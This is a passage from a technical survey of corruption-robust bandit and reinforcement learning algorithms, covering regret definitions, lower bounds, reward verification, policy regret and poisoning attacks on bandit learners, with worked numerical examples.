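| Tsallis-INF, converted | C | Σ log T / Δ(a) | A single best arm | 1,000 |
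| BARBAT | C | Σ log² T / Δ(a) | None of these | 1,000 |
| SAMBA | C / Δ | K log T / Δ | α small relative to the gap | 10,000 |

Liu and colleagues call SAMBA's bound asymptotically optimal, which is right if the gap stays fixed while C and T grow. The bound is weaker for small gaps. The analysis requires α to be below Δ / (μ* − Δ). With a best mean of 0.8, this limit is 0.6 for a gap of 0.3 but about 0.013 for a gap of 0.01, so a designer needs some idea of the gap beforehand. The bound's log T term also contains 1/α, so it grows faster than 1/Δ as the gap shrinks. SAMBA's advantage is speed, because each round takes about K additions and multiplications, whereas Tsallis-INF has to solve an optimization problem.

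A small design choice can also multiply C by 1/Δ in the regret. Follow-the-regularized-leader and online mirror descent, two standard ways of deriving multiplicative weights, give the same algorithm when the learning rate is fixed but different algorithms when it decreases over time. Follow-the-regularized-leader applies the current rate to all past losses, while mirror descent keeps each loss at the rate used when it arrived. Amir and colleagues prove that under corruption, follow-the-regularized-leader has regret of order C, while mirror descent can have regret of order C/Δ.

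Suppose two actions have losses 0.45 and 0.55, and for the first 100 rounds the adversary shows a loss of 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse. This changes each loss by 0.55 per round, so C = 55. After those rounds, the better action's observed cumulative loss is 100 higher than the worse action's, and the gap then shrinks by only 0.1 per round.

- Follow-the-regularized-leader favors the wrong action for about 1,000 more rounds and loses about 110 in total, which is 2C.
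- With a rate proportional to 1/√t, mirror descent gives the corrupted early rounds much more weight than later ones. The better action catches up only after about 12,100 rounds, for a loss of about 1,210, or 22C.

### When a unit of corruption costs more than one

In the best bounds for the ordinary bandit, C is multiplied only by a constant. The factor can be larger for generalized linear bandits, where an action's mean reward is an increasing function of the weighted sum of its d coordinates rather than the sum itself, as in linear bandits. When the rewards are clicks, this function is usually the logistic, which turns any number into a probability.

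*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) proves that every algorithm has true-reward pseudo-regret of at least order dC on some problem, once T is at least of order dC. The adversary sees the learner's action before changing the reward, and C counts only changes to the rewards of actions the learner played.

The proof uses d problems with the same actions, each with a different best action. Whenever the learner plays the best action, the adversary lowers its reward to match the distribution of the others. The learner cannot tell the problems apart, so on average over them it plays the best action in 1 round out of d. With d = 10, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the adversary lowers the reward by 0.1 in about 1,000 rounds, for a total corruption of 100. The learner loses 0.1 in each of the other 9,000 rounds, for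 a total regret of 900, or nine units of regret per unit of corruption. An adversary that had to act before the learner drew its action would need to lower the best action's reward in all 10,000 rounds, for a total corruption of 1,000. In an ordinary bandit with K arms, seeing the chosen arm lets the adversary multiply the regret per unit of corruption by K.

Kim and colleagues' upper bound for their algorithm has a corruption term of order d(1 + κ)C. Here κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the reward function, so it is large if some actions have success rates close to 0 or 1. They show that the algorithm's regret can actually grow with κ, using a problem with two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that rarely succeeds. If the rare success rate is 1%, κ is about 100, and a corruption budget of 10 can erase all of that action's successes for about 1,000 rounds. Playing that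 action in all those rounds gives a regret of about 490.

The algorithm keeps choosing a bad action even though erasing its successes makes it look worse, because the algorithm weights each observation in proportion to the slope of the logistic curve at its current estimate. A run of zeros pushes the estimate toward the flat end of the curve, where each new zero gets almost no weight. The set of plausible parameter values then shrinks too slowly to rule out that the action is good, and the algorithm, like UCB, favors actions that might be good. Whether another algorithm can avoid κ and achieve order dC is an open question.

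### Buying some true rewards

The lower bounds hold because the learner observes only rewards that the adversary may have corrupted. If it can also check some of the true rewards, for example by auditing a transaction, a loss proportional to C is no longer inevitable.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner choose in each round whether to check the true reward of the arm it plays. The adversary sees the chosen arm and may falsify every unchecked reward. Regret is measured with true rewards.

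The simplest method, Secure-ETC, checks the reward of every exploratory play until it has identified the best arm with error probability 1/T. It then plays only that arm and ignores all further rewards. Corruption doesn't hurt it because its estimates never use corrupted rewards. Its expected regret is of order Σ log T / Δ(a), as in an uncorrupted bandit, and its expected number of checks is of order Σ log T / Δ(a)². For two arms with a gap of 0.3 over a million rounds, that is about 150 checks and a regret of about 46, ignoring constants, even if every unchecked reward is corrupted. Secure-UCB, which mixes checked exploration with exploitation throughout, achieves the same orders.

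Rangi and colleagues also prove that if the number of checks grows more slowly than log T, for example like √(log T), some attack makes the regret of any consistent algorithm grow faster than log T.

Small gaps require many checks. With a gap of 0.001 and a million rounds, log T / Δ² is about 14 million checks. If the learner can make at most B checks and the adversary has no limit, Rangi and colleagues prove that for some problem the regret is at least of order T√(K/B). The hard case has a gap of about √(K/B), the smallest that B checks can reliably detect. Here are the values of this bound for two arms and a million rounds, without the constant.

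| Checks B | Regret, T√(K/B) | Regret plus checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 | 100,200 |
| 2,000 | 31,600 | 33,600 |
| 8,000 | 15,800 | 23,800 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 200,000 | 3,200 | 203,200 |

If one check counts as much as one lost reward, the sum of regret and checks is lowest at about 8,000 checks. In general, this sum is at least of order T^(2/3). Restoring the √(KT) rate that Exp3 achieves on observed rewards would require checking a constant fraction of all rounds.

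When C is also limited and the adversary must act before the learner's draw, a capped number of checks can still help. Secure-BARBAR checks the first B/K plays of each arm, then runs BARBAR. If an epoch's estimate is too far from the arm's checked average, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. With 10,000 checked plays per arm, that average is accurate to about 0.016 with 99% probability, so no amount of later corruption can shift an estimate much beyond that. The corruption term becomes K times the smaller of C and T / √(B/K), up to logarithms. With a million rounds, two arms, C = 200,000 and B = 20,000, the factor multiplying K is 10,000 instead of 200,000. Against an adversary that sees the chosen arm, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for learners that know C, but leave the case of unknown C open.

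*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) applies the idea to a team of agents that work on the same bandit problem, score each outcome on several objectives and combine the scores into one number. Each agent recommends an arm to the others, with a confidence interval computed only from checked rewards, and the others ignore recommendations whose intervals are too wide or too low. With about K log(·) / Δ² checks across the whole team, all agents settle on the best arm and the team's regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption. For 20 arms, five objectives, 10 agents, 10,000 rounds, a smallest gap of 0.2 and a 1% failure probability, this is about 10,700 checks out of 100,000 plays, if the unspecified constant is 1. In Shi's simulations with corruption proportional to the total number of plays, regret fell sharply once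 the number of checks passed a threshold of this form.

Checks can also teach the learner whom to believe. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026), rewards come from several evaluators, each of which may be reliable in some situations and biased in others. The learner audits a share p of rounds to learn when each evaluator deserves trust. With high probability, regret on true rewards is at most about

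√(TV / p) + d√T + εT

apart from logarithms. V measures how complicated the pattern of trustworthiness may be, d is the dimension of the problem, and ε is the bias that the learner tolerates in an evaluator it still trusts. The square root with p in it comes from rounds in which the learner trusts the wrong evaluator, each of which can cost up to 1. The term εT is the familiar linear cost, because a tolerated bias of ε in every round adds up to a corruption level of εT. With a million rounds, V = 10 and p = 1%, the trust term is about 31,600, and a tolerance of 0.01 adds 10,000. Audits cannot reduce the 10,000 unless the learner also lowers its tolerance.

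A true reward may itself carry little information. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies how to choose between prompts or other configurations of an AI system when cheap scores from a language model can misrank them. The learner deploys a configuration, sees a cheap diagnostic such as the type of request, and then decides whether to buy a trusted assessment. Trusted assessments distinguish good configurations from bad ones only for some diagnostics. The learner has a list of candidate sets of these informative diagnostics but doesn't know which set is correct.

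The number of audits depends on how hard it is to cover all the candidates. Wu measures this with a number τ*, which is 10 if there are ten candidate sets of equal size that don't overlap, because an evenly spread audit then has a one-in-ten chance of being informative. For a family of problems with d independent directions of improvement and an effect of size Δ, the learner needs on the order of

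dτ* / Δ² audits if the informative diagnostics follow a simple structure, and d(τ*)² / Δ² if they are diffuse.

With d = 5, τ* = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the requirement is 5,000 or 50,000 audits, compared with 500 if every audit were informative. With far fewer audits, regret grows in proportion to T for any policy. These results assume that the learner's list contains the correct model. In Wu's synthetic experiments, errors in the assumed model could erase or reverse the advantage of a method that chose its audits adaptively. The tests on recorded AI tasks did not validate a complete system that learns where to audit.

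## When the adversary reacts to the chosen action

In the standard model, the adversary sets an observed reward for every arm before the learner chooses one. But a bot that waits to see which advertisement appears changes only that advertisement's reward, so the others have no observed reward in that round. Observed-reward regret still requires those missing rewards, because the comparator's total includes rounds in which the learner played a different arm.

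### Filling in the rewards nobody saw

Suppose again that the true reward is 0.8 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B in each of 10,000 rounds. The adversary shows a reward of 0 whenever the learner plays A and leaves B's rewards unchanged. The learner plays A 100 times, then switches to B for the remaining 9,900 rounds.

The learner's true total is 80 + 4,950 = 5,030, and always playing A would have earned 8,000. True-reward regret is therefore 2,970.

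The learner's observed total is 4,950. A's observed total depends on what A would have shown in the 9,900 rounds when the learner played B, and the log doesn't contain this information. There are two natural assumptions:

- The adversary changed nothing in those rounds, so A's reward stayed at 0.8.
- The adversary would have shown 0 if the learner had played A, so A's reward was 0 in every round.

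| A's reward when unplayed | A's observed total | B's observed total | Observed-reward regret | Sum of largest changes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7,920 | 5,000 | 2,970 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 8,000 |

The adversary used 0.8 × 100 = 80 units of corruption, whichever assumption is right. The 2C inequality holds in each row if C comes from the same row. Combining the regret of 50 from the second row with the 80 units actually used would bound the true-reward regret by 50 + 160 = 210, but it is 2,970.

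Wang and colleagues study an adversary that reacts to the chosen action, and define C as the corruption applied to the arms the learner played. They bound the difference between true-reward and observed-reward regret by 2C, which is correct if the rewards of unplayed arms are unchanged. The difference is then at most C, because the adversary changes the comparator's rewards only when the learner plays the comparator, and those changes cancel in the regret.

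The assumption about unplayed rewards also determines whether the earlier reduction to an adversarial bandit works. Under the first assumption, A's reward is 0 if the learner draws A and 0.8 if it doesn't, so Exp3's estimates of A's reward average 0 even though the table mostly contains 0.8. Under the second assumption, A's reward is 0 whether or not the learner draws it, and the reduction works. Exp3 then has regret of at most about 167, but this bound applies only to a table of rewards that mostly never appeared.

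*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the second assumption. An adversary that reacts to the chosen arm is equivalent to one that plans a change for every arm before the draw and then carries out only the change for the arm drawn. The paper's strong measure of corruption adds up the changes to the arms the learner played, which gives 80 here, while its weak measure adds up the largest planned change in each round, which gives 8,000. The strong measure is never larger than the weak one, so if two regret bounds have the same coefficient, the one that uses the strong measure is the better guarantee.

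### Policy regret

Under the second assumption, we ask what would have happened if the learner had played A throughout and the adversary had reacted to that. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) base a different definition of regret on this question in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Their adversary can also remember earlier rounds, so a reward may depend on all the learner's actions so far. They use losses, but the definitions are equivalent for rewards. Let gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t after the learner has played a₁ to aₜ.

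ordinary regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

policy regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ gₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ gₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

The first formula evaluates the comparator on the rewards produced by the learner's own history. Arora and colleagues describe this as the adversary reacting to the learner's actions while the learner secretly plays something else. A learner can make this kind of regret small without earning much. Suppose the adversary always responds to a particular action by setting every arm's reward to 0 in the next round. A learner that always plays this action earns almost nothing, but so does every comparator, so the learner's ordinary regret stays below a constant.

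Policy regret removes this loophole, but no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T against every adversary. The proof uses only the learner's first move.

1. Choose an arm that the learner plays first with some probability p above 0.
2. If the learner does play it first, every arm pays 0 from round 2 onwards. Otherwise every arm pays 1.
3. The learner loses p(T − 1) on average, compared with always playing a different arm.

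With two arms, the adversary can choose an arm that the learner plays with probability at least ½, so the learner loses about 5,000 in reward over 10,000 rounds. The learner's ordinary regret is 0 because all arms give the same reward after round 1.

A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the learner's last m actions. The method of Arora and colleagues divides the game into batches of τ rounds, plays one arm throughout each batch and gives the batch's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current arm, so it behaves as if the learner had always played that arm. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

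τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm with fewer observations. For Exp3, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), which gives a bound of order (m + 1)(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With two arms, a million rounds and m = 1, the batches last about 47 rounds and the bound is about 42,700, compared with about 3,100 for the ordinary regret bound from which it is derived.

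Arora and colleagues did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proved that it is, up to logarithmic factors, when losses may drift. The lower bound holds even if the adversary only adds a loss each time the learner switches arms, which is a special case of m = 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) then settled the question by proving the same rate for switching costs in the standard adversarial bandit setting.

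The definition also applies to reinforcement learning. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses it for games in which the players see only part of a changing situation. The opponent's behavior in each episode depends on the learner's last m policies, and it stays the same once the learner has used one policy m times in a row. The comparator is the best fixed policy, evaluated against the response that policy would have produced.

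### A corruption budget limits the difference

Policy regret and true-reward regret can differ greatly when the adversary is unrestricted. In the example, the adversary would have shown 0 in all 10,000 rounds to a learner that always played A. Always playing B is then the best fixed choice, and policy regret is 5,000 − 4,950 = 50, while true-reward regret is 2,970.

They are similar for any fixed comparator arm a if the true rewards don't depend on the learner's actions and the adversary has a budget that lets it change the learner's rewards by at most C in total, whichever arms the learner plays.

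1. If the learner had played a throughout, its total would have been within C of a's true total.
2. In the actual game, the learner's total is within C of its own true total.
3. Policy regret against a is the difference between these two altered totals, so it is within 2C of true-reward regret against a. This holds for every arm, so it also holds for the maximum over arms.

The adversary in the example applied a total corruption of 80 against a learner that soon stopped playing A, but it would have applied 8,000 against one that kept playing A. Its budget in this sense is 8,000, although the corruption in the log adds up to only 80. If the budget is instead 80, the adversary can show 0 for A only 100 times. Always playing A then gives an observed total of 7,920, and policy regret is 2,970, the same as true-reward regret.

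True-reward regret and policy regret can also differ by exactly 2C. Suppose the learner always plays B, and the adversary uses its total corruption of C = 80 to raise B's observed reward to 1 in 160 rounds. If the learner had always played A, the adversary would have used the same 80 to lower A's observed reward to 0 in 100 rounds. True-reward regret is 3,000, and policy regret is 7,920 − 5,080 = 2,840.

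The budget therefore serves the same purpose as a limit on the adversary's memory. An adversary that punishes the learner's first move forever needs a budget proportional to T. With a smaller budget C, an algorithm whose true-reward regret is at most R has policy regret at most R + 2C, however much the adversary remembers.

### Poisoning attacks

The attack in the example needs little corruption because the learner quickly stops playing an arm that seems to give no reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that this works in general against UCB and ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually plays the arm with the best average so far and occasionally plays one at random. The attacker wants the learner to play an inferior arm, called the target. Whenever the learner plays another arm, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make that arm look worse than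 the target. A learner with logarithmic regret plays arms that look inferior only about log T times, so the attacker corrupts only about log T rewards.

Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round. The attacker doesn't need to know the arms' true means, because it keeps its own averages and lowers each non-target arm's average to a safe margin below the target's. For UCB with two arms and a margin equal to the noise level of the rewards, the learner plays the better arm at most about 126 times in a million rounds, with high probability.

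Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know which algorithm the learner uses. It causes regret proportional to T while changing the rewards by a total of order log T. They measure regret on the rewards before tampering. They attribute the contrast with the robust algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues to the fact that the adversary in those papers has to act before the learner chooses an arm.

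Algorithms for adversarial bandits are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) lets the attacker prepare a complete table of false losses in advance and show the learner the entry for whichever arm it plays. The learner behaves exactly as if this table were the real environment, so its regret guarantee holds for the false losses.

In the running example, the false table gives A a reward of 0 and leaves B at 0.5. Exp3's regret on this table is at most about 167, and each play of A adds 0.5 to it, so Exp3 plays A at most about 333 times on average. It therefore plays B at least 9,667 times, and its true-reward regret is at least 2,900. The total corruption is at most about 267. A learner with a better regret guarantee can be attacked with less corruption, because it abandons A sooner.

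This attack requires the target's loss to stay below the maximum by some fixed amount. For a target that always has the maximum loss, Ma and Zhou have the attacker lower the target's loss by an amount that shrinks over time, which keeps that loss slightly below the losses of the other arms. Against Exp3, the total attack cost and the number of rounds in which the learner plays another arm are both at most of order T^(3/4).

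In all of these attacks, the learner converges on the arm that looks best. Its regret is low on the attacker's planned rewards but grows in proportion to T on true rewards, even though the attacker actually applies little corruption. Low observed-reward regret is therefore no evidence of low true-reward regret if the observed rewards of unplayed arms come from the attacker's plan.

Some attacks can succeed without causing high regret. Ma and Zhou describe a seller who wants a website to recommend one of two equally popular products. If the site always recommends that product, it has no regret under any of these definitions, but the other seller loses every recommendation. A regret bound can also allow this when the products are nearly equal. If their rewards differ by 0.01, always choosing the worse one gives a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is within Exp3's bound of 167.

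### How much a budget helps the learner

When a learner doesn't know a limit on C, low regret in an uncorrupted problem makes it easier to attack. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R when C = 0, for any R up to T/16, then a corruption level of 2R is enough to force regret proportional to T on some problem. Liu and Shroff interpret their attack as showing that no good stochastic algorithm is robust to targeted corruption, but this is too strong for a learner that knows a limit on C.

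Two problems that look the same to the learner show where 2R comes from. In both, B pays 0.5.

1. In the first problem, A pays 0.2 and nobody tampers with the rewards. If the learner's regret is at most 100 in 10,000 rounds, it plays A at most 333 times.
2. In the second problem, A truly pays 0.8. The adversary shows 0.2 every time the learner plays A, so the learner behaves as it did in the first problem.
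3. The adversary spends 0.6 on each play of A, for a total of at most 200, or 2R.
4. The learner plays B at least 9,667 times and loses 0.3 each time, for a total of at least 2,900.

Wang and colleagues use a result of this kind to rule out several kinds of guarantee for learners that don't know C. Suppose a learner's regret is at most of order T^α + C^β. Without corruption, its regret is at most of order T^α, so corruption of order T^α can make its regret proportional to T. The bound must still hold in that case, so T^(αβ) must be at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 1/α. With the usual √T regret, the corruption term is therefore at least of order C². For the same reason, no algorithm has a bound that combines a power of log T with any fixed power of C.

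A learner that knows C can do better with the wider uncertainty margin that Lykouris and colleagues use, which adds C/n after n plays of an arm. In the running example with C = 80, the margin after 100 plays of A includes 0.8, so a run of 100 zeros doesn't rule A out. Wang and colleagues show that arm elimination with this wider margin also withstands targeted corruption. The algorithm drops an arm with gap Δ after at most about log T / Δ² + C/Δ plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T / Δ + C. Over all the arms, the corruption term is of order KC.

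They also prove that no algorithm can improve on KC by more than a constant factor, even if it knows C. The proof uses the same idea as Kim and colleagues' proof for generalized linear bandits. Each of K problems has a different good arm, and the adversary hides that arm's reward whenever the learner plays it. Suppose there are 10 arms, the good one gives a reward of 0.1, the others give 0, and C = 100. The adversary can then hide the good arm's reward for 1,000 plays. In the first 5,000 rounds, at least half of the arms get no more than 1,000 plays each. If the good arm is one of these, the learner never sees a reward from it and loses about 400 or more.

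When C is unknown, Wang and colleagues eliminate arms in phases. Each phase lasts twice as long as the previous one and assumes half as much corruption, up to a cap. Later phases may assume too little corruption and drop the best arm, but an arm of nearly the same value remains. The regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the bounds for 10 arms and a million rounds, with a gap of 0.3 for every inferior arm. It omits constant factors throughout and logarithms in the last row.

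| Adversary and learner | Bound on true-reward regret | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before the draw, C unknown (Tsallis-INF, converted) | Σ log T / Δ(a) + C | 424 | 514 | 1,414 |
| Acts after the draw, C known | Σ log T / Δ(a) + KC | 514 | 1,414 | 10,414 |
| Acts after the draw, C unknown | √(KT) + KC² | 4,162 | 103,162 | More than T |

C has a different meaning in the first row, because the other two rows count only changes to the arm the learner played. In the running example, C is 8,000 under the first row's definition and 80 under the definition used in the other two.

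Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for unknown C, with a bound of order √(KC) × T^(2/3). This bound is worse than the one in the last row for small C, but better once C exceeds about T^(4/9), which is about 464 for a million rounds. The algorithm tolerates more corruption because its regret without corruption is higher.

### When the true rewards are adversarial too

In the results so far on true-reward regret, each arm's true reward comes from a fixed distribution or stays constant. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) instead lets an adversary choose every true reward before the game. A separate attacker with budget C changes the reward of the arm the learner plays. In the paper's example, a network sends data along one of several paths. Delays vary unpredictably even without an attack, and an attacker who detects which path is in use can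 flood it with dummy traffic.

Their benchmark uses true rewards for the comparator and corrupted rewards for the learner. In the running example, it gives 8,000 − 4,950 = 3,050, which is the true-reward regret of 2,970 plus the 80 that the attacker removed. This benchmark differs from true-reward regret by at most C, because only the learner's total changes. It suits a flooding attack, which actually slows the learner's data, provided the attacker would not have flooded the comparator's path. If the attacker would have flooded whichever path the network used, policy regret is the fairer comparison.

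Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm with regret of order √T on every uncorrupted two-armed problem can have regret close to linear in T when C is only slightly larger than √T. Exp3 is vulnerable in this way because it divides each observed reward by the probability of playing the arm. If this probability is 0.01, lowering the observed reward by 1 lowers the arm's estimated total by 100. An attacker that acts after the draw can corrupt only the rounds in which the learner plays that arm.

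The algorithm of Yang and colleagues, which needs to know C, compensates for this with a bonus. Whenever it plays an arm whose probability p is below the lowest value q at which it has played that arm so far, it adds C(1 − p/q) to the observed reward, up to a maximum of 1. Dividing by p turns the bonus into C(1/p − 1/q). As the probability falls, these terms add up to C(1/p − 1). If the probability has never been below p, a budget of C can lower the estimate by at most C/p, so the bonuses cancel almost all of the damage. They also make the algorithm overestimate arms that the attacker ignored. The resulting regret is of order

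√(KT log K) + KC log T

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues extended the problem to linear bandits, where the true rewards in each round come from a hidden vector that an adversary may change. For corruption after the draw, their regret bound on true rewards is of order √(d³T) + dC, where d is the dimension. They left open whether the first term could be d√T, the rate without corruption. Di and Gu show that it can. For K actions, their bound is of order

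√(dT log K) + dC

apart from logarithms. For 10 dimensions, 1,000 actions, a million rounds and C = 100, this is about 9,300, compared with about 32,600 for the earlier bound. Their algorithm limits the weight that it gives any single observation, so an attack on a rarely played action has less effect. It requires C in advance. For infinite sets of actions, Di and Gu obtain d√T + dC by applying the algorithm to a fine grid of actions, which takes too much computation to be practical.

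The adversary may choose each hidden vector in response to the learner's earlier actions. The comparator is scored on the vectors from the actual game, even though the adversary might have chosen different ones if the learner had played the comparator throughout. Because the true rewards can depend on the learner's actions, the 2C bound on the difference between policy regret and true-reward regret no longer applies.

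Di and Gu give two reasons why an attacker's changes cannot simply be treated as part of the adversarial rewards, even when the adversary can choose any true rewards.

The corruption depends on the action the learner drew, so no hidden vector chosen before the draw can account for it. Suppose there are three actions, and the third action's vector is the sum of the other two. If their true rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the attacker shows 0 whenever the learner plays the third, no hidden vector produces the rewards 0.2, 0.3 and 0. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues similarly note that changes in the hidden vector can represent only linear corruption. This argument depends on the linear structure. In an ordinary bandit, any combination of rewards between 0 and 1 is possible, so the attacker's planned changes always form a valid table of rewards.

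The second reason, which also applies to ordinary bandits, is that Di and Gu measure regret on the clean rewards. In the running example, treating the attacker's plan as the adversary's rewards gives a valid adversarial bandit with A at 0 and B at 0.5. The learner's regret in that problem is 50, but it has lost 2,970 in clean rewards by playing B instead of A.

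## Comparing with the best policy of the uncorrupted environment

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that have later effects. For example, a shop that persuades a customer to subscribe today collects payments for months. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At every step, the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In an episodic MDP, the learner starts again after H steps. A policy specifies an action for each state and step, and its value is its average total reward per episode. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

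An adversary in an MDP can change where actions lead as well as what they pay.

### Two comparators and two sets of values

Let M be the clean process, and let Mₜ be the process that the learner faces in episode t, after any corruption. V(π, M) is the value of policy π in M, πₜ is the learner's policy in episode t, and T is now the number of episodes. The comparator can be π*, the policy with the highest value in M, or π̃, the fixed policy with the highest total value over M₁ to M_T. Either comparator can be scored in the clean or the corrupted processes:

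clean comparator, clean values: Σₜ [V(π*, M) − V(πₜ, M)]

clean comparator, corrupted values: Σₜ [V(π*, Mₜ) − V(πₜ, Mₜ)]

corrupted comparator, clean values: Σₜ [V(π̃, M) − V(πₜ, M)]

corrupted comparator, corrupted values: Σₜ [V(π̃, Mₜ) − V(πₜ, Mₜ)]

The top formula corresponds to true-reward regret and the bottom one to observed-reward regret.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers. Each customer is an episode of 11 months with two states, subscriber and non-subscriber. In the first month, the shop sends either offer A, which wins a subscription with probability 0.8, or offer B, which wins one with probability 0.5. In each of the next ten months, a subscriber pays 1 and a non-subscriber pays 0, so offer A has value 8 and offer B has value 5. For the first 4,000 customers, a competitor diverts offer A to the spam folder, so nobody who is sent it subscribes. In those episodes, offer A has value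 0, although subscribers still pay 1 a month and the shop's records are correct.

| Benchmark | Always A | B for 4,000 customers, then A | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean comparator (A), clean values | 0 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Clean comparator (A), corrupted values | 0 | −20,000 | −2,000 |
| Corrupted comparator (B), clean values | −30,000 | −18,000 | 0 |
| Corrupted comparator (B), corrupted values | 2,000 | −18,000 | 0 |

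Comparing the learner with the best policy for the corrupted rewards is of little use when both are evaluated on the true rewards, because that policy may not be the best one for the true rewards.

In most episodic models, as in this example, a corrupted transition actually moves the learner to the state the adversary selected, and the learner collects its later rewards from there. Correcting the log would not bring back the lost subscribers, so corrupted values measure the shop's revenue. Clean values measure how well the same policies would do without the competitor, which matters if the shop will still use what it has learned once the attack ends.

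### Corrupted rewards with fixed transitions

If the adversary changes only rewards, the results for bandits carry over. The transitions stay fixed, so a policy visits each state and takes each action with the same probabilities in every episode. Its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, so each policy is like an arm. Let C be the sum, over all episodes and steps, of the largest change to any reward at that step. No policy's value in an episode can change by more than that episode's share of C, so the proof of the 2C inequality still works.

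With 20 states and two actions there are about a million policies, so a bandit algorithm that treated each as a separate arm would need more than a million episodes to try each once. But policies share states, so one episode provides information about many of them. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm whose regret on corrupted rewards is of order HS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, however the adversary chooses those rewards. Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. For 20 states, two actions, five steps and a million episodes, HS√(AT) is about 141,000, while the largest possible regret is five million.

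The self-bounding constraint also carries over. The gap of an action in a state becomes the reward lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, and the expected number of visits replaces the expected number of plays. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) uses it to prove a bound on regret with corrupted values of order

U + √(UC), where U = H²S⁴A log² T / Δ

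plus a term of order log² T that depends on neither the gap nor C. Δ is the smallest gap. Without corruption the whole bound grows like log² T, which *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives as a typical stochastic rate for MDP algorithms that also achieve √T against adversarial losses.

The conversion adds 2C when regret is measured on clean values. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) make this conversion in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* when they compare their results with earlier ones. They list an earlier bound of min{G + √(GC), √T}, where G depends on the gaps, as min{G, √T} + C, and explain in a footnote that the original uses a different definition of regret.

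### Why corrupted transitions are harder

When only rewards are corrupted, regret measured on corrupted values stays of order √T even if the adversary changes every reward. Corrupted transitions remove this guarantee, because the same policy may then visit different states in every episode. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* with a problem that works like a combination lock.

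1. An episode passes through H layers, each with a state labelled 0 and a state labelled 1. In each layer, one of the two is on the path to a high reward at the end. The adversary tosses a new coin for every layer and episode to decide which.
2. A secret combination of H bits, the same in every episode, determines the correct actions. If a layer's bit is x, the correct action is x in the state labelled 0 and the opposite action in the state labelled 1.
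3. On the path, the correct action leads to the next state on the path. The wrong action leads off it, with no way back.
4. The learner sees the labels 0 and 1 equally often whatever it does, so the labels contain no information about whether it is still on the path. Only the final reward does.

A fixed policy that follows the combination earns the high reward in every episode, so the best policy in hindsight is very good. To match it, the learner has to find one combination out of 2^H, which is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms. The regret of any algorithm is at least of order

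min{√(2^H T), T}

With 20 layers there are about a million combinations, so regret grows linearly in T for roughly the first million episodes. If the coin tosses came out the same in every episode, the learner could instead record where each of the roughly 80 state-action pairs leads and then plan a route.

Tian and colleagues treat the adversary as an opponent whose actions the learner cannot see. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves that even a learner who sees the actions can have regret of at least order min{T, 2^H}, in a game of constant size where the opponent uses the same policy in every episode. Because that policy can depend on everything that has happened in the episode, the opponent can make the game behave as if it had hidden states. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret of order √(H⁴S²AT) is possible against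 the best policy that depends only on the current state and step, but computing the learner's actions can still be impractical.

One response is to use a weaker comparator, such as the minimax value, which is the most a player can guarantee against any opponent. Tian and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) against this value. Liu, Wang and Jin illustrate the drawback with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. Choosing at random achieves the minimax value of 0, so it has no regret by this measure, but always playing paper would have won every game in the first half and drawn the rest.

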